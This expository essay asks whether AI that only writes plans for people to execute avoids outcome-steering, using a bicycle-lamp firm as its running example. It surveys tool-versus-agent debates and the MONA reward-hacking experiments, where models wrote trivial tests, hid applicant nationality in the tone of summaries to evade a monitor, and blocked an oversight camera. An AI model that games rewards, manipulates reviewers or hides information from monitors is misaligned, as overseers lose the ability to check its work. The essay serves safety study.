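# Breaking real-world goals into designs, protocols and documents that people carry out

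## Outcome goals, artifacts and the people who carry them out

An organisation can give an AI system an outcome to bring about, such as an approved drug or a product that sells, and let it act, for example by placing orders, running advertisements and changing course when something goes wrong. Or it can ask the system only for designs, protocols and other documents, which people then read and carry out. The second arrangement appeals to people who worry about what a powerful AI system might do if left to act alone. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that many proposals for "oracles", systems that only answer questions, have the oracle write plans for people to carry out.

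This way of working is much older than AI. General staffs, engineering offices and planning ministries all write instructions for other people to follow, so much of what we know about it comes from cases that didn't involve computers.

### The terms

An *outcome goal* is a goal stated as a condition of the world ("the drug has approval"), regardless of how it is reached. An *artifact* is a finished piece of information that someone can inspect before anyone acts on it, such as a design, protocol, plan, report or piece of code. The drawing of a bicycle lamp is an artifact in this sense, but the lamp itself is not. An *artifact chain* is a sequence of artifacts that people carry out to achieve an outcome goal. A *planner* is the person, staff department or AI system that writes the artifacts, and an *executor* is whoever acts on one. A *handoff* is the point where work passes from one planner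 or executor to the next.

Plans also differ in whether they respond to new information. In a *fixed plan*, which engineers call "open loop", the planner writes every step beforehand and nothing that happens changes them. A boiler on a timer works this way, heating the house from six to eight whatever the temperature. In an *adaptive plan*, or "closed loop", later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, just as a thermostat turns the heating on or off depending on the temperature. An artifact chain can be either. It is fixed if the planner writes every document at the start, and already partly adaptive if the planner waits for the prototype before writing the price list.

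*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot write down. An experienced assembler can feel when a screw in soft plastic is tight enough, but would struggle to describe that feeling in a work instruction.

Finally, *outcome-steering* means choosing actions or outputs for their predicted effects on the world. Arbital calls this consequentialism and breaks it into four abilities: predicting what different actions would lead to, ranking those results, searching for actions that lead to highly ranked ones, and outputting the actions found. A chess program that searches far ahead does all four within the game. By this definition, a system that only writes documents can steer outcomes if it chooses the documents based on what it predicts will happen when people act on them.

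### Ten thousand bicycle lamps

Suppose a small firm wants to sell 10,000 bicycle lamps in a year, with under 2% returned. This is an outcome goal with two conditions. The condition on returns matters because a firm can often raise sales in ways it will regret. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where worse search results make people search more and click on more advertisements, so revenue rises until users leave.

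The firm needs at least seven artifacts to get there.

| Artifact | Who carries it out | What information comes back | Can anyone judge it before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market study | The owners, who choose a type of lamp and a group of buyers | Sales by type of buyer, months later | The method, yes; the forecast, no |
| Drawings | Toolmakers and assemblers at the factory | Queries, prototype measurements | Largely, against a lamp standard |
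| Supplier specification | The buyer at the firm and the supplier's staff | Quotes, samples, faulty batches | Largely, from samples; later batches may differ |
| Test plan | Laboratory technicians | Measurements and breakages | Its coverage, yes; how well it predicts returns, no |
| Safety file | Staff who handle labels, complaints and recalls | Complaints, accidents | Its completeness, yes; hazards nobody foresaw, no |
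| Price list | Shops and the web store | Orders at each price | Hardly, beyond the arithmetic |
| Launch plan | Marketing staff and retailers | Clicks, orders, reviews | Hardly, beyond dates and budget |

The drawings are the easiest to judge. For a rear lamp, ISO (2023), the international standards body, asks for at least 2.5 candela (the unit of luminous intensity) along the lamp's axis and at least 1 candela within five degrees of it. Weaker minimums apply out to 110 degrees on either side, and the lamp may not exceed 12 candela at or above the horizontal. Without involving a customer, an optical engineer can estimate these values from the lens drawing and the light source's data sheet, and a technician can then measure a prototype on a bench.

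A lamp that meets the standard may still be the wrong lamp, though. ISO allows a rear lamp to flash between one and four times a second, but notes that some countries forbid flashing lamps on bicycles. A drawing can therefore meet the standard and still describe a lamp whose flashing mode is illegal where the firm means to sell it. NASA distinguishes verification ("Was the end product realized right?") from validation ("Was the right end product realized?"). Verification can start with drawings and calculations, but validation needs realistic conditions and typical users. For the lamp, that might mean lending prototypes to twenty commuters for a wet November. The firm can do this before the first sale, so it doesn't have to choose between judging the lamp on paper and waiting for the year's figures.

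The test plan belongs partly in that middle ground. For battery lamps, ISO (2023) sets requirements for corrosion resistance, water resistance and a low-battery indicator. A companion part, ISO (2023), covers fastenings and includes a vibration test. A reviewer can see immediately whether the plan leaves one of these out. But customers also return lamps for reasons a water test can't detect, such as a bracket that doesn't fit their handlebar or a change of mind.

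Under the product safety regulation of the European Union (2026), a manufacturer must analyse the risks and draw up technical documentation (the safety file) before the product goes on sale. An inspector can check that file the same day. Because problems may still emerge later, the manufacturer must also keep the file up to date and available for ten years, investigate complaints and accident reports, keep a register of them, and act immediately if the product turns out to be dangerous. The regulation therefore rules out a fixed plan for this link.

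An accountant reading the price list can confirm that each price covers its costs, but not much more. The marketing researchers Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester once put the same item of women's clothing into different versions of a mail-order catalogue at $44, $49 and $54. According to Chicago Booth's *Yours for Only $19.99*, it sold about equally well at $44 and $54, and clearly better at $49. Few people would have predicted that order from reading the catalogues. Once someone has run such an experiment, though, the results make it a little easier to judge a price list before using it. In a later review, *Price Cues and Customer Price Knowledge*, Anderson and Simester (2008) report that a $9 ending raised demand in all three of their field experiments, most of all for items the retailer had not sold before. These results give the lamp firm some reason to charge $29 rather than $28, but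 they don't show whether it should charge $29 or $39.

Launch plans are no easier to judge in advance, even for people with long experience, because each plan combines many guesses about what will work. In 2012 a Microsoft employee proposed a new way of displaying advertisement headlines on Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and nobody worked on it for more than six months. Then an engineer tested it on live users, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi and Thomke report that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results. At Microsoft as a whole, a third of the ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. These were changes to large websites that many people had already tuned, so a new lamp may offer easier gains.

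AI systems can already write many such documents well. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabeled AI and human work products on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They rated 47.6% of the best model's products as good as or better than the human expert's, and updated results for newer models raised the top figure to roughly 74%. But the graders judged only the documents, and nobody built or launched anything from them. Two experts agreed on these judgments only 71% of the time. The tasks also left out physical work, extensive tacit knowledge and communication between people, which make up much of the work after a handoff.

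### Does it work, and who is steering?

The two main questions about an artifact chain are whether it reaches the outcome goal as well as a planner who acts directly (performance) and whether it keeps outcome-steering out of the AI system (control). The owners of the lamp firm may care only about performance. Control matters to people who fear that an AI system will pursue a goal in ways its users never wanted. Arbital traces many of the feared behaviours, such as deceiving programmers or resisting shutdown, to outcome-steering combined with enough knowledge of the world.

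The answers can differ because the same document can come from different processes. Two AI systems could each give the firm the same price list, with the lamp at $29. One followed the owners' rule by doubling the $14 unit cost and rounding up to the next price ending in 9. The other predicted sales and returns for thousands of possible price lists and chose the one with the best forecast. The shop staff would do the same things with either list, and the firm would sell the same number of lamps. Only the system that searched through forecasts did any outcome-steering. The firm could not tell from the price list or from good sales figures which system it had bought.

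Ought (2022), a research organisation, makes a similar distinction between two ways developers might train an AI to advise on business decisions such as product launches. They can reward it for decisions that turned out to make money, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Ought also describes a mixture, in which people use their own judgement to come up with several options that look about equally good, and a predictor of long-term results picks among them. A system can therefore steer toward outcomes to a greater or lesser degree. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is doing so, because one trained on past profits may have picked up habits that used to make money, without forecasting anything. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism.

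The two questions conflict most when feedback arrives. Suppose customers start returning the lamps in January because the bracket cracks in the cold. The owners could respond in two ways, with people carrying out every step in both. They could read the complaints, decide that the bracket needs a tougher plastic, and ask the AI system for a new drawing. They would stay in control, but this would take their time and they might overlook something. Or they could give the system the complaints and tell it to get returns below 2%. It might redesign the bracket, probably sooner than they would have. It might also rewrite the returns form so that fewer customers bother to finish it, which would meet the goal as stated.

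How much protection those people provide is in dispute. In *Implicit consequentialism*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2016) considers a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do. He argues that all its consequentialism comes through the user's thinking, but adds that such a system may still be optimising internally. A speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* sees the difficulty in the plan itself, because a system trained to give reasonable-seeming plans might give harmful ones that look reasonable. If so, an approval step helps only to the extent that the approver can tell what the plan would do.

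### What a chain may lose

People who doubt that chains perform well suspect three losses: adaptation to feedback, tacit coordination and speed.

Fixed plans are the hardest to adapt. If a third of plausible ideas do harm, as they did at Microsoft, a launch plan that includes a dozen plausible ideas and doesn't allow any to be dropped will keep the harmful ones until the end of the year. An adaptive chain can drop them, but each correction requires another artifact and handoff, and the planner learns only what the executors think to report.

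Tacit coordination is the adjusting that people do without writing anything down, as when an assembler takes a part that does not quite fit to the designer's desk. Written instructions depend heavily on it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write a specification for the same project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The specifications for the colleague stated the aim and omitted what an expert would know or could find out, while those for the AI system gave step-by-step instructions with compulsory check-ins. Nobody carried out the specifications, so the study shows only what writers believe their readers need. Still, it suggests that a short document works between colleagues because the reader supplies the rest, which an AI planner cannot count on when writing for a factory it has never dealt with.

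How much a handoff slows the work depends on how quickly results come in. Ten thousand lamps a year is about 27 a day. If the true return rate is exactly 2%, the first hundred lamps will bring four or more returns about one time in seven, so four early returns prove little. After a thousand lamps the difference between 2% and 4% is clear (20 returns against 40), but at an even pace that takes more than five weeks, plus the time it takes for lamps to break in use. Adding two days for a person to read and approve a new drawing hardly matters then. On a website where a test can give a result within hours, as Bing's did, the same two days would be most of the delay.

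Several kinds of evidence bear on these losses, and none covers everything. Arguments are mainly about who is in control. Formal results can quantify the loss from a fixed plan or a slow step, but under assumptions that a real firm may not meet. History and field studies show what planning staffs and written procedures did in practice, usually without a comparison group. Experiments provide comparisons, but on smaller tasks. Some test factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking a reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones. Trials in which people act on an AI system's advice come closer to the arrangement itself. Case reports, on subjects from drugs moving toward approval to shops under AI direction, follow a chain through to its outcome, but seldom include a comparison with a rival that acted directly.

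## Arguments about whether human execution takes the steering out of the AI

### Reporting a plan instead of executing it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which argued against GiveWell recommending the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected partly because the institute seemed to have neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool displays the calculation in a form people can follow, including the likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes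 the route can change a setting and get another. The program isn't designed to get the driver to take the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky had already heard several replies in conversation. Some people expected powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He saw no reason why a tool couldn't go through a set number of rewrites and stop. Others pointed out that a planner may need more data, and that collecting data means acting on the world. Karnofsky would have the tool explain what data to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. They could drop review steps once they learned from experience that those steps weren't needed. He took more seriously the worry that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer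 Gwern, makes this case at length. But Karnofsky doubted that such developers would take the time to use the institute's safety theory either.

Karnofsky's tool still does some outcome-steering, since it searches through actions and puts forward the one with the best forecast. It differs from an agent because its score counts different effects. A map program can score each route by how many minutes it would take if somebody drove it. It could also score each *display* by how many minutes the driver will spend on the road after seeing it. A program built the second way could get a better score by describing a fast but dull motorway as scenic to a driver who likes scenery, even though it only shows maps.

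Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that a safe version is much harder to build than to describe. Google Maps doesn't need to model the driver's mind because drivers understand routes. A program that plans a cure for a disease must model the world well enough to predict what the plan would do, and model the user well enough to work out what the user wants and can follow. Even then, the user may be unable to check the program's explanation. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can confirm by reading a DNA sequence that it will make a working drug. Developers might respond by rewarding plans that users feel they understand, but the program would then select explanations for their effect on the user, as the scenic motorway map does. Yudkowsky also admitted that, despite thinking hard about it, he had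 not got far in stating precisely what people gain when a person approves an AI system's suggestion.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, considered which plans a very capable tool would favour if asked to prevent human suffering. The winning plan would look more like a list of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, run a certain program and email a certain politician than like "kill all humans", which people would reject. Readers would depend entirely on the tool's summary to know where the instructions led. Armstrong therefore thought that nearly the whole problem lay in choosing the criteria for a good summary. For example, if the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan that forcibly changes their minds would meet it.

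Armstrong did find one benefit in human execution. A plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail, because the people carrying it out would soon become suspicious and stop. But a tool that predicts this will also rank plans higher if people can't stop them, or won't want to until it is too late. The lamp firm might get a plan that opens with a two-year supply contract and heavy penalties for leaving. A commenter on his essay pointed out that much depends on whether the quantity being maximised includes people's reactions to seeing the plan.

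### Scoring advice as if people had already accepted it

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that developers who optimise an AI adviser for results also optimise it for getting its advice accepted, because advice that nobody follows achieves nothing. He proposes a design rule in which developers instead score advice by the result they would expect if the client followed it. The score then doesn't depend on how likely the client is to accept the advice, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

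Suppose the lamp firm's AI adviser finds two plans. Plan A would earn $60,000 if the owners followed it, but it looks odd, so there is only a 50% chance that they would. Plan B would earn $50,000, and the owners are 90% likely to follow it. For an adviser scored on actual results, A is worth $30,000 and B is worth $45,000, so it recommends B. It would score even higher by describing A so misleadingly that the owners were sure to follow it, which would raise A's value to $60,000. For an adviser scored on the results a plan would produce if followed, A is worth $60,000 however the adviser describes it.

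This works well for a single decision. But a plan that takes a year gives the owners many chances to stop, and a score that assumes only the first acceptance still goes up if they don't use those chances, so the plan with the two-year contract would still do well. A developer could instead assume that people carry out every step. But then a plan that fails when one shop forgets to put up a poster scores as highly as a plan that would still work, so the firm gains some control but loses some performance. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be those with the most appealing advice, just as false news can draw more readers than true news.

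The rule about advice is part of a larger proposal that Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. It replaces one system that pursues a broad goal with many systems that each perform a task with limited time, resources and scope. For engineering design, he sketches a conversational program that finds out what the client wants, another that turns this into technical specifications, and a core that generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. None of them is assigned to bring about some state of the world. People oversee the work because designing something for them includes finding out what they want, so Drexler regards their involvement as a source of value as well as a safeguard.

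Drexler applies the same approach to medicine. Soares, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, had warned that a very capable system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody does biomedical research as a single task. Some people develop techniques or model cells, while others run experiments, compare proposals or treat patients, and the law already requires human oversight of much of this work. A system that only models cells has no reason to plan a kidnapping. Drexler also thinks that people can keep making the large decisions without falling behind. Missile defence is too fast for decisions by committee, but a strategy takes months or years to carry out, which leaves people time to choose it. A system able to make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer its users several excellent options.

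In a later essay, Drexler describes an "open agency", in which several AI models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people use the criticisms to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Further systems monitor the results, which people use to revise the plan. He thinks a single agent may be fine for driving or board games, where one player makes fast decisions. He sees an open agency as a natural fit for building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug, which need many skills coordinated over a long time. The agents that carry out the plan may themselves be AI systems, so the safety of Drexler's design comes from separating the roles and doesn't depend on people doing the work. A chain in which people carry out documents that all come from one unchecked planner lacks that separation.

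Nate Soares objected that dividing a system into services only moves the problem. Either the services are too weak to do what makes general intelligence useful, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose all the same difficulties. In the lamp firm's chain, that one would be the service that writes the launch plan, since the work requires understanding buyers, competitors, retailers and the law. Drexler's model does not require weak parts, and he notes that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. In the 2019 report, he argues that capable systems could deceive people together only under peculiar and fragile conditions. This argument addresses the fear of a conspiracy better than it addresses Soares's objection, because an honest critic can still fail to see what a clever plan would do, especially if it was trained on the same data as the planner.

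Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had put a related dilemma to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He used his own essay as an example. Nearly every sentence drew on his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to divide that understanding between an "essay-writing service" and an "AI safety service". Ngo also noted that the service that combines the others would need broad knowledge and long planning horizons, so it might be the agent that everyone was trying to avoid. And if a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI system's advice, the shareholders may see no reason to keep one. He still thought that a very capable system of services would be considerably less likely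 to cause a catastrophe than an equally capable single agent.

### Whether the danger is in the plan itself

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an AI whose plans people carry out in a long written debate in 2021. Ngo asked about a system that only writes down plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked in return how the system chooses which plans to write. He argued that if it designs tiny machines and outputs DNA sequences for them, it makes no obvious difference whether the sequences go straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

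Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan, but isn't designed to get the plan carried out. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat less dangerous if anyone could build it. But he argued that someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, and the plans would then be as effective as an agent's. A plan that would harm its readers in the hypothetical situation might also harm them in reality. For Yudkowsky, the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe because it leaves all the work to Ngo.

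Raemon's dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, makes the argument without any AI system. It considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, since those help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get many details right to respect them. Someone who asks for a hundred plans would therefore be wrong to expect fifty of them to be reasonable. It is hard to find a plan that both works and is harmless, whoever carries it out.

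This argument relies on an imagined count of all possible plans, but no real planner picks from them at random. A system that has learned from human writing would probably answer a request for a hundred lamp launch plans with a hundred ordinary ones, full of discounts and shop displays. The argument applies more strongly when the user wants a plan much better than any that people have come up with, because the planner then has to search where human examples give little guidance. The lamp firm may never need such a plan, but someone seeking a cure that every laboratory has failed to find probably does.

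Ngo objected in the comments under the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because chess programs search extensively and play far better than people without acquiring any resources. So its form alone can't show that curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

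Other commenters thought that chess is safe because programmers can limit the program's search to legal moves. One imagined a planner free to search the real world for ways to win. It might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, to hint at an affair he had there. Another suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Ngo accepted that an extremely powerful planner would be dangerous at almost any task, but he was asking about the first system able to do each task well, which might not need to be much of an agent.

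In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said machine-checkable proofs were a much easier case than science, for reasons that apply directly to protocols. If a computer can check every step of a proof, people can rely on the proof without trusting or understanding the system that found it, but they have to judge a scientific result themselves. A system doing science also has to form hypotheses about the real world. To design an experiment, it has to search for set-ups according to what they would cause, which is already a kind of planning. He thought a system that only analysed data from experiments it had no part in would be somewhere between a theorem prover and an active scientist.

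### The search inside the planner

Together, these arguments suggest four places to look for steering toward an outcome in a chain of designs, protocols and documents: the search inside the planner, the signal developers trained it on, the person who divides up the goal, and the loop in which people report results and ask for new documents.

To find any steering in the planner's search, the firm would need to know what the planner searches through and what its score predicts. A program that designs the lamp's lens might try a million shapes and simulate how much light each sends in each direction. This search is powerful, but it resembles a search for chess moves, because the program can only output shapes and its score covers only light. A program that tries a million launch plans and predicts sales for each has to predict what buyers, shops and the firm's own staff will do. The people who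 carry out the plan are then part of what the program searches over, so anything that changes their behaviour can raise the score.

Looking for an explicit search may not be enough to tell whether an AI is steering, though. In Yudkowsky's example of a cat catching a mouse, much of the cat's brain may run no search and just match what it sees to stored patterns. The patterns all lead towards the mouse because each past failure changed the cat's brain a little. Arbital's pseudoconsequentialism, mentioned earlier, works the same way in an AI system trained on past sales.

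### Training on process or on outcomes

Developers can reward a system for how things turned out (outcome-based training) or for whether a reviewer judged each step sensible before anyone knew the result (process-based training). Ought's two ways of training a business adviser, described earlier, are an example of this choice. The difference matters most when one document sets the standard for a later one.

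*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of process-based training at Google DeepMind. The aim was to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, particularly when this takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, each action is credited with its own reward and all later ones. This total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) keeps only the first term and adds an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn to act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer.

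Suppose one AI system writes the lamp's test plan and then the drawings, and technicians judge the drawings by that test plan. The reviewer gives a demanding plan 0.9, and the drawings then pass 60% of the tests, for a total of 1.5. The reviewer gives an easy plan only 0.8, but the drawings pass every test, for a total of 1.8. With γ at 1, ordinary training favours the easy plan. MONA compares only the reviewer's scores for the plans, so it favours the demanding one. If the reviewer can't tell the two plans apart and gives both 0.9, MONA favours neither, while ordinary training favours the easy plan even more strongly than before.

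The first experiment closely resembled this. The researchers had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code, and they scored the code by the share of those tests it passed. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same scores. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

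In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that rarely set off the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

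This result is worrying for artifact chains because the hidden message was in a document that looked fine to an inspector. It also suggests that a firm could reduce the risk by choosing a different training method, without having to find the message.

The third experiment was a grid world in which a program earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the game after one box. Programs with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With accurate approval scores, the program trained with MONA, which had a short horizon, pushed in a single box, as intended. Noisier scores made a program with that horizon more likely to fail at the task, but there was still a somewhat longer horizon at which it did the job without cheating.

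Farquhar and colleagues also tried putting outcomes back into the approval score. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval. The system being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone. A firm's reviewers therefore have to approve a document based on whether it looks right to them before anyone carries it out. A reviewer who checks last month's sales before scoring last month's launch plan has gone back to outcome-based training.

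MONA leaves two problems that matter a great deal when people carry out the documents. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that detects the expected tests and prints the expected answers. The researchers' formal analysis also shows that the system still has an incentive to influence the reviewer who scores its current document. They advise developers to make each step no larger than a person can evaluate accurately. A person can probably do that for a one-page change to a bracket, but probably not for a complete launch plan.

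Requiring human approval also limits performance, because a reviewer who judges ideas in advance will block some of the best along with the worst. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A system that depends on human approval would have had trouble learning that move. It would have had similar trouble finding Bing's profitable headline change, which managers had given low priority.

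### Dividing the goal and feeding back results

Even with a planner that only does what its reviewers approve, somebody has to decide which documents to ask for. When the lamp firm's owners list the seven artifacts themselves, they have already judged that sales depend on price, design and promotion, and that lobbying the standards committee is not part of the job. If they ask the AI system for "whatever documents would get returns below 2%", they hand over that judgement. Each document on the system's list may be harmless and easy to check, but the system can still steer through its choice of documents, for example by giving three pages to the returns form and one to the bracket. This is a very small version of the combining service that worried Ngo. Ngo's essay example and Wentworth's doubts about factoring problems suggest that people will often be tempted to let the AI divide up the goal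 because they find that the hardest part.

A feedback loop can steer outcomes even if nobody hands control to the AI. Suppose a firm that sells lamps asks a language model each month for five new product descriptions, tries them all on its web store, keeps the one that sells best and asks for five variations on it. The model forecasts nothing and earns no reward, but after a year the firm has chosen one of 5¹² (about 244 million) possible paths by its effect on sales. In this case, the steering comes from the procedure the owners set up. If exaggeration sells lamps, the description will become more exaggerated, and the owners may not notice because each month's change is small.

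A firm can control the planner and still learn from results, because results can come back as information rather than as reward. If the owners put January's complaints into the request for a new bracket, the system learns that the plastic cracks in the cold and can design around it. If they also reward the system for lower returns in February, they train it to favour anything that lowers returns, including a longer returns form. MONA lets the system see what happened after its last step and forbids only using that outcome to score the step, so an adaptive chain can work with process-based training. Outcomes still influence the system, since the owners will approve different drawings after a bad January, but only through what the owners have understood.

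### How capable the planner has to be

Some of these arguments hardly apply to a weak planner. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system, and his worry about plans that people won't want to stop applies only if the planner can predict the people carrying them out over months. The search-for-plans argument applies only to tasks beyond what people can already do. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky thought a system at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably be safe to question, and was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. Ngo expected a wide range of systems between those that can do useful research and those that could take over the world. They had no agreed way to measure where a given system falls, so their debate offers little help to a drug company trying to judge whether its planner is too capable.

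Checking gets harder as planners improve. Karnofsky's case for tools depends on people being able to follow the displayed calculation, which is easy for a road route but may be impossible for a plan that no person could have devised. The case for process-based training weakens for the same reason, but more slowly, because reviewers reject what they can't follow and so lose some performance before they lose control. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, and recommended better monitoring first. They warned that if developers trained later systems against the monitors, those systems might learn to evade them.

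The effects of rewards and loops don't depend on a highly capable planner. The model that hid nationality in its summaries was small for its time, and it learned to do so through trial and reward. A firm that keeps whichever returns form brings in the fewest returns will end up with a form that discourages them, even if an intern writes the drafts.

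## Formal results on fixed plans, divided knowledge and slow steps

A firm that keeps people in control will want to know how much performance it loses by doing so. Computer scientists and organisation theorists have partly answered this while studying other problems, such as how to schedule jobs or where to place sensors.

### The adaptivity gap

Suppose the lamp firm has three candidate plastics for its bracket, each with an even chance of surviving the cold. Under an adaptive plan, the firm tests one plastic at a time and stops when one survives. It always runs the first test, has a ½ chance of needing the second and a ¼ chance of needing the third, so it runs 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 tests on average. Under a fixed plan, it always runs all three. Either plan finds a good plastic unless all three fail, so both succeed 1 − (½)³ = 87.5% of the time. An adaptive clinical trial that drops a failing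 dose partway saves effort in the same way. But a laboratory can run the fixed plan's three tests at the same time. If each test takes ten weeks, the fixed plan takes ten weeks, while the adaptive plan takes 17.5 on average.

In other cases a fixed plan does far worse than an adaptive one. Suppose there is a prize behind one of *n* doors, a note on the wall gives the number of the right door, and a person may open only one. Under an adaptive plan, the person reads the note before choosing a door and always wins. A fixed plan must name the door before anyone reads the note, so it wins on average once in *n* attempts. With 100 doors, the adaptive plan wins 100 times as often.

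Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed a measure for this difference, the *adaptivity gap*. For a given type of problem, it is the expected value of the best adaptive plan divided by the expected value of the best fixed plan, in the worst case:

gap = max (value of best adaptive plan ÷ value of best fixed plan)

A gap of 1 means that feedback never helps. For the doors, the gap is *n*.

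A planner could write down "Open the door named on the note" beforehand, yet the instruction counts as adaptive because the step depends on what the executor finds. An artifact chain can therefore adapt without sending anything back to the planner, provided the planner has foreseen what the executor might find and the executor can recognise it. However, there can be too many possible findings to write a page for each. Twenty yes-or-no results can come out in about a million ways. Sometimes a short rule covers them all. In one example by Dean and colleagues, with twenty items to pack, the best plan branches into at least 184,756 different endings, but it fits in a sentence: pack an item of type A if the remaining space is an odd number, and of type B if it is even. They note that it isn't clear whether every best plan has a description of manageable length.

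### What makes the gap small or large

Their main problem, the stochastic knapsack, is about packing items of known value but uncertain size, and it also describes scheduling jobs of uncertain length before a deadline. One of their examples, put into weeks, could describe a lamp firm with ten weeks until a trade fair and three equally valuable jobs. The display stand always takes eight weeks. The website takes two or six and the sample batch takes four or nine, with equal chances in each case. The best fixed order finishes 1.5 jobs on average. An adaptive plan starts with the website, then moves to the stand if the website took two weeks or to the samples if it took six. This plan finishes 1.75 jobs on average, 7/6 as many as the best fixed order.

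Dean and colleagues proved that a good fixed order always achieves at least a quarter of what the best adaptive plan would. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found cases where the best adaptive plan achieves about 1.37 times as much as the best fixed order, so the worst-case ratio lies between 1.37 and 4. Feedback is worth more if going over the limit forfeits everything, as when a drone's battery dies and all its samples are lost. For that version, they narrowed the range of the worst-case ratio to between 2 and 8.47.

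They also calculated that, in the version where an overrun forfeits everything, a single look at the results can raise the expected value by up to 69%. When every item is small compared with the knapsack, their method without any looks guarantees a value within a factor of 8 of the best adaptive plan. That factor falls to 6.75 with one look and about 5.4 with many, so the first look accounts for about half of the improvement.

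The gap is also small for goals with diminishing returns. Say the firm gives free lamps to fifty cyclists and hopes they will recommend them. Because the cyclists' friends overlap, each extra recipient adds less than the one before. Some cyclists never fit the lamp, but the others make up for much of what they would have contributed. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that if returns diminish in this way and an extra pick never does harm, the gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, under limits such as a maximum number of picks. A fixed list can therefore achieve at least 63% of what the firm would get by seeing how each cyclist responded before choosing the next.

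Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, allowed much more general restrictions on the steps, such as a limit on how far a robot may travel, and still found a gap of at most 3. Their proof shows how to build a fixed plan. A planner can simulate the best adaptive plan, drawing the result of each step at random, and write down the steps taken. On average, carrying out that list achieves at least a third of the adaptive plan's value.

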